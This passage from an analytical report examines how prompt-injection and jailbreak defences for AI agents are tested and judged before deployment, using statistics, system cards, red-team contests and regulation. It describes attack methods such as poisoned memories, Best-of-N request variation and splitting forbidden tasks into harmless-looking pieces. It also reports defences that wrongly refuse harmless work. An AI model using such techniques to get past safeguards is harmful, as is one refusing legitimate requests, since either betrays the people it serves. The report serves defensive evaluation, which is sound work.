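The defence learns from its failures, so its memory was empty at the start and the earliest attacks succeeded. A developer can, however, fill the memory in advance with lessons from red-teaming. The rules it learns may not help against an attack unlike any earlier one. The system also learns nothing from harm that the judge misses, and the judge in these experiments was the same model as the agent.

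The memory is another target for attackers. *Self-Evolving Defense* cites work in which poisoned memories compromised agents in later sessions. An attacker might also provoke failures so that the system writes rules that block legitimate work. Something similar happened without an attacker when the judge mistook harmless tasks for harmful ones. Adding a fixed set of rules lowered the agent's score on harmless tasks from 66.9% to 64.7% and raised refusals from 0% to 5.1%. When the system kept learning during those tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1%.

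A compromise is to let the system learn for a while and then freeze its rules. In a test on another model, GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time without the defence, 13.4% when the rules stopped changing after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when they kept changing. The frozen rules gave less protection, but a red team can test them before customers rely on them, whereas rules that change every day may soon differ from the ones the red team tested.

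### Does attack research lead to protection?

GPT-Red and PIPETTE turn attacks into training data, but most attack papers don't go on to improve a defence. Youqian Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the field rewards finding weaknesses more than fixing them. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defences, or 1.24 attack papers for each defence paper. The ratio was 2.10 among papers from security conferences and journals, and 1.12 among papers from AI venues.

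The ratio depends heavily on which reviews are counted. A review of attacks by outsiders who see only a model's outputs cites 34 times as many attack papers as defence papers, while a review of certified robustness cites far more defences than attacks. The ratio also depends on how papers are classified. Zhang counts tools that protect people from facial recognition, such as Fawkes, as attacks because they make a recognition system fail. Counting the 48 attack papers in that one review as defences would lower the overall ratio to about 1.05. Zhang acknowledges that citations in reviews show how reviewers present the field and don't measure everything it produces.

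The argument about standards of proof is stronger than the count. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions. For example, attacks that reconstruct training data from a model's updates often work best when each update uses a single record, which is rare in practice. But reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and datasets, survive adaptive attacks and leave the system useful. Attack researchers also get a new target with every new model, and the next attack may make a published defence look worthless.

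Part of this inequality is unavoidable because the burden of proof falls on the defence. But reviewers could still ask for evidence that the conditions in attack papers are realistic, without accepting weaker evidence for defences.

Zhang considers two counter-arguments. One is that the field may need more attack research at this stage, because nobody can build good defences before understanding how systems fail. Premature defences could also mislead the people who rely on them. Zhang accepts this for new areas but not for well-studied ones such as adversarial examples and membership inference. If the imbalance came only from early exploration, it should have shrunk as the field matured, but it widened between 2017 and 2022. (Later years are hard to judge because reviews take time to cite new papers.)

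The other counter-argument is that defences already exist but few organisations can use them. A defence may slow a product down, reduce its accuracy or require new hardware, and companies often keep secret the defences they use. More papers would not solve these problems. Zhang partly agrees and extends the proposal to engineering, maintenance and the sharing of lessons from industry. However, Zhang adds that secret defences give other researchers nothing to examine or improve. The paper does not specify which incentives would work.

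How useful attack research is depends more on whether someone uses the results to train or redesign a system than on how many attack papers appear. We also can't determine the right balance between attack and defence research by counting papers, because the two overlap. PIPETTE would probably count as a defence paper, yet it depends on two earlier attack tools, and GPT-Red is an attacker built to improve a defence.

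### Publishing or withholding attack tools

Publishing attacks lets other defenders learn from them, but it also helps attackers. Nasr and colleagues published the methods they used against twelve defences. A university team, He and colleagues, then used one of those methods, a search that evolves a pool of attacks, to test PIPETTE. This search succeeded more often than the other search they tried in every comparison across models and defences. Without it, the highest success rate they measured for an adaptive attack on their trained agents would have been 5% instead of 10%. The team also used released code for RL-Hammer and PISmith, so it did not have to invent those attacks itself.

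OpenAI published GPT-Red's training method and examples of attacks but kept the model internal to keep its harmful skills away from attackers. An attacker working from the paper would still have to do a lot of work and pay for a lot of computing, while one with the finished model could start attacking products at once. If OpenAI released the weights, it could not take them back.

Withholding GPT-Red prevents other defenders from running it against their own agents and outside researchers from repeating the test that produced the 0.05% figure. Secrecy also may not keep a technique from attackers for long. Another group independently discovered the attack that imitates a model's own reasoning at about the same time as OpenAI.

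The case for publishing is strongest when developers can update the defence and have had time to do so. It is weaker when they can't, as with protected artworks already online. In both cases, researchers can warn the developer first and publish general methods without ready-made attacks. The developer of a model as capable as GPT-Red could let vetted outsiders submit defences for the model to attack, and publish the results. Others could then check the developer's claims without receiving the model's weights, although they would have to trust the developer to run the tests honestly.

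## From test results to a decision to deploy

Once a red team has finished, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough to release the system. Even if every attack failed, some risk remains. Suppose a team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The team can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out a rate of 0.5%. After $n$ failures and no successes, the upper limit $p_U$ satisfies

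$$(1-p_U)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Lowering the limit to 0.05% would take about 6,000 failures. The limit also covers only the attack that the team ran.

The formula assumes independent results, and a large test may have fewer of these than it has attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test of agents that use a web browser. Attackers made ten attempts in each of 110 environments, and none succeeded when all the safeguards were on. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper limit would be 0.27%. But ten attempts in the same environment probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the test would contain only 110 independent results, and the limit would be 2.7%, which is the more cautious figure to use.

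### How risk grows with repeated attempts

OpenAI reported that GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 succeeded in 0.05% of attempts. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is about 39%.

This calculation can be badly wrong, because some test cases are much easier to break than others. An average of 0.05% could mean that an attack on any case works once in 2,000 attempts. Then 1,000 attempts would break 39% of the cases. It could also mean that one case in 2,000 breaks every time and the others never do, so that 1,000 attempts would break no more cases than one attempt. If $p$ is the success rate on a single case and $\bar p$ is the average over cases, then

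$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^k,$$

where $k$ is the number of independent attempts on each case. The left side is the share of cases that really break, and the two sides are equal only if all cases are equally hard.

Anthropic's results show how large the difference can be. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for several leading developers, ran an attacking program called Shade against coding agents, making 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Some runs included *probes*, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The third column of the table shows how many scenarios would break if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

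| Model, with thinking enabled | Successful attempts | Scenarios expected to break | Scenarios that broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 40 | 31 |
| Fable 5.1 with probes | 2.05% | 39 | 18 |
| Opus 5 with probes | 0.39% | 22 | 11 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 18 | 7 |

The formula can also underestimate the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, and one who finds a working attack can reuse it on other targets.

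In 2024, John Hughes and colleagues described Best-of-N jailbreaking, which randomly changes a forbidden request until one version works. With 10,000 versions of each request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o. The success rate rose smoothly with the number of versions, so the researchers could forecast the results of long runs from shorter ones.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained such curves in 2025. For any single request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially. If many requests are very resistant, however, the average over requests shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts:

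$$\text{share unbroken after } k \text{ attempts}\approx C\,k^{-b}.$$

An attack might still fail on 40% of requests after 100 attempts, 20% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000. To extrapolate to more attempts, a tester needs the results for each request, because the average success rate doesn't show how many requests are resistant.

Forecasting is harder when a test finds no failures. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed estimating the probability that a model would misbehave on each query, even when that probability was tiny, rather than recording only whether it did. The highest probabilities in a sample rose predictably as the sample grew, which allowed forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. These forecasts assume that later queries resemble the test queries, which is reasonable for ordinary users but not for an attacker who searches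 for unusual ones.

### The cost of false alarms

A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests will block 10,000 a day if it receives a million. If 100 attacks arrive on the same day and the filter catches 95, fewer than 1% of the blocked requests are attacks, so reviewers will spend almost all their time on requests from honest users. Agents make the problem worse because a filter may check everything an agent reads. At the same error rate, a task that involves 70 harmless documents has an even chance of at least one false alarm.

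Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much harm an attack does. Let $A$ be the number of attacks, $s_0$ and $s_1$ their success rates without and with the filter, and $H$ the harm from one success. Let $M$ be the number of harmless requests, $f$ the share wrongly blocked, and $c$ the cost of blocking one. The filter does more good than harm if

$$A\,(s_0-s_1)\,H>M f c.$$

If the filter lowers the success rate of those 100 attacks from 20% to 1%, it prevents 19 successful attacks but also blocks 10,000 harmless requests. The filter is worth using if one successful attack does more than about 526 times the harm of one wrongly blocked request. A stolen bank password probably does that much harm, but an offensive limerick doesn't.

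Anthropic accepted extra false alarms with Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking than earlier ones. Fable 5.1's misuse filters block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's. On most of its products, Anthropic sends requests flagged as possible hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users with harmless requests still get an answer.

### When layers help and when they don't

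Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if they miss exactly the same attacks. To work out the combined rate, a tester has to know how often the second filter misses attacks that have already got past the first, which can't be learned by testing each filter separately.

Gray Swan later trained a stronger version of Shade and ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The last column of the table shows the success rate with probes divided by the rate without them. This ratio is a rough estimate of what share of the attacks that work on the model also get past the probes.

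| Model, with thinking enabled | Success without probes | Success with probes | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

The probes stop four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed against Opus 5 but only one-fifth of those against Sonnet 5, perhaps because Sonnet 5 already resists the kinds of attack that the probes catch. A developer who measured the probes on Opus 5 and assumed the same reduction for Sonnet 5 would predict an attack success rate of about 4%, a quarter of the actual rate.

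Layers are most likely to fail together when they rely on the same evidence, as all three layers of TriShieldRAG did when planted documents outnumbered genuine ones. Anthropic's strongest setting for agents combines probes that examine incoming text with a filter that examines the actions the agent is about to take. An injection that reads like an ordinary office note may get past the probes, but it still has to make the agent do something harmful, which the filter may detect. An attacker who can query the whole system will still look for an attack that beats both layers, so the red team should attack the whole system too.

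A new layer of defence can also create a weakness. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter against hacking sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, an older model. All the successful attacks were on Opus 4.8, and none were on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against malicious users had therefore made honest users more vulnerable to prompt injection. The comparison may somewhat overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because it answered only the requests that the filter let through. Anthropic is working on how the filters interact.

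### Setting the standard before the test

If a company chooses its standard after seeing the results, it can choose one that the system passes. Suppose the company with the email assistant decides beforehand to release it only if the test shows, with 95% confidence, that an attacker who knows the defence can steal data from fewer than 5% of mailboxes. With 200 test mailboxes, this allows at most four leaks. In the invented report on the assistant, 46 mailboxes leaked when such an attacker had 1,000 queries, and four leaked when the attacker had 20. A manager who wants to launch on time could easily justify using the 20-query test, which the assistant passes. The company therefore has to set the number of queries in advance, along with the 5% limit. It also has to set the number of mailboxes, because a team that keeps adding mailboxes until the result looks good no longer has 95% confidence.

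The right standard depends on how much harm one successful attack would do. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much they add to what the attacker could already do, how many kinds of task they work on, how much effort it takes to turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them. Agreeing before release on what counts as a jailbreak helps avoid disputes like the one in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Soon after launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Both had an interest in how the term was defined, since a stricter definition would favour Anthropic.

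AI companies' published thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, which determines how strong its safeguards must be. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* explains that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had hacking ability classed as "critical" under a framework it first published in December 2023. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the released model, GPT-6 Astra, as able to find unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved versions, and closer monitoring. Attack tests then have to show whether such safeguards are strong enough.

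A company can also change its own thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic substantially revised this policy in February 2026, arguing mainly that the overall risk depends on what every leading developer does.

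Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced in November of that year that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that "they were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Pausing releases costs a company revenue, so the decision is better evidence that test results matter than a written policy is. But Anthropic both set the standard and judged whether its filters met it. Outsiders could check that judgement if Anthropic published the standard and the results. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture could also check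 it, using the "employee-like access" that Anthropic has given them.

A company can release a system with restrictions instead of withholding it entirely. Anthropic offers the same model to the public as Fable, with strong safeguards on hacking and biology, and to vetted organisations as Mythos, with fewer safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable's safeguards allow Anthropic to make it available to everyone. The email company could similarly release its assistant but block it from sending messages to new addresses, which would remove the easiest way to steal mail.

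### Repairing the defence and testing again

A developer that can quickly detect and fix a failure can accept a higher attack success rate. If attackers make 2,000 attempts a day and 0.05% succeed, about one attack will succeed each day. A developer that needs a month to notice and fix the problem will suffer about 30 successful attacks, while one that needs a day will suffer about one. This argument doesn't apply if a single success would be a catastrophe, or if the developer has published the model's weights, because it can't repair copies on other people's computers.

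Anthropic had to make such a repair in 2026, after a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, and the attacker can now work on getting past the filter.

The developer should repeat the attack tests whenever it changes the model, the defence or what the system is allowed to do, and whenever a much better attack appears. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier test periods to check that old weaknesses had not returned, then ran its latest automated attackers. Small changes in settings can invalidate a result. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier tests of Claude models "without thinking" had run with thinking because the default setting had changed.

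### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

With each major model, leading developers publish a *system card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In the material released with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still face filters outside the model, and OpenAI looks for abuse afterwards and acts against those responsible. OpenAI adds that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones, so the gain in safety did not come from refusing more requests of every kind.

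Anthropic reports several tests of resistance to prompt injection, and the results for Fable 5.1 depend heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan built one benchmark from 1,804 attacks in its public contests, chosen because they worked on many models. Against Fable 5.1, 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 1.0%. The original Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on its coding scenarios and the stronger version in 56.87%, both without probes. The benchmark covers different tasks from Shade's, so the attacker doesn't explain the whole difference, but a reader who saw only the benchmark would think the model much more resistant.

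Anthropic hired outside teams to look for jailbreaks that would make Fable 5.1 help with hacking. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no jailbreak that worked across tasks, but reported 11 possible successes. One was work that Anthropic allows. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that each looked harmless. Four of the ten produced a working exploit, but only with the help of a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well alone, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. The testers could have checked this by giving the weaker model the same tasks without Fable 5.1's help.

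These reports can't show whether Fable 5.1 or Astra is harder to attack, because the companies used different tasks, attackers and definitions of success. They are more useful for comparing each model with its predecessor, as long as the company ran the same test on both.

### Outside testers and prize contests

Gray Swan also runs the Arena, a website where people compete for money by attacking AI models. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a new version that opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the contest. Gray Swan runs private arenas for tests too sensitive for the public. Participants in these are vetted and sign confidentiality agreements, and the models sometimes have no safeguards.

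A contest can attract people no company would have thought to hire, such as the Melbourne lawyer who performed best in the original Arena. In the first contest, in 2024, skilled contestants could usually jailbreak even the most resistant models within about a day. It now takes more technical skill to attack agents, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. This makes success rates harder to compare over time, since a fall may mean that models have improved or that the best attackers have stopped taking part.

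Microsoft similarly says it set up its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), announced in July 2026, because many serious failures occur in particular languages, regions or specialist fields, and no single internal team knows them all. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* reports that the alliance supports 18 university laboratories on six continents with unconditional gifts. Emily Tseng's laboratory at the University of Washington received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026). Because the gifts carry no conditions, researchers are free to publish unfavourable findings, but they also have no duty to test a particular product before its release. Microsoft therefore still needs testers who have that duty.

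### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders were involved in them. Neither law sets a maximum attack success rate, so a developer can comply by testing with a weak attack, as long as nobody challenges its methods.

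Governments and companies are still working out common methods. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes joint work with the US government on shared datasets and procedures for adversarial tests. Amodei's essay proposes a stricter law. According to Ortutay's summary in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the law would require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. It could also block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Such a law would take the final decision away from the company that profits from the release, but the regulator would need attackers at least as good as the company's own.

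### A checklist for someone else's evaluation

The table applies eight questions to Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 against prompt injection.

| Question | Answer for Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Did the attacker adapt to this defence? | Only partly. Gray Swan trained the original Shade on the test scenarios, but against earlier Claude models. The browser attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7. |
| How many attempts did the attacker get, and what does the percentage count? | Shade got 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic reports successful attempts and broken scenarios separately. |
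| Is there a result without the defence? | Yes, for every test with Shade and for the browser test. |
| Did the test cover the system people use? | Mostly. It included the switch to older models, but the coding results leave out the filter on actions that is now standard in Anthropic's coding product. |
| What does the defence cost honest users? | The injection results give no false-alarm rate for the probes. |
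| How bad were the successes? | Anthropic checked those in the browser test by hand and rated them all low in severity. It gives no such rating for the coding test. |
| Did a stronger attacker change the result? | Yes. With probes on, the number of coding scenarios broken rose from 18 to 36 out of 40. |
| Who ran the test, and what result would have stopped the release? | Gray Swan, which works for Anthropic, ran Shade, and Anthropic ran the browser test. The injection results come with no maximum acceptable rate. |

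Anthropic published enough for a reader to find most of these weaknesses, which is more than many papers on defences do. A company that wants to use Fable 5.1 to write software should base its plans on the 36 broken scenarios. It could reasonably give that number less weight, because few real attackers can practise on the exact task and then try 200 times. But it should keep passwords and customer data away from any agent that reads text from strangers, and require a person's approval before the agent changes anything the company can't restore.
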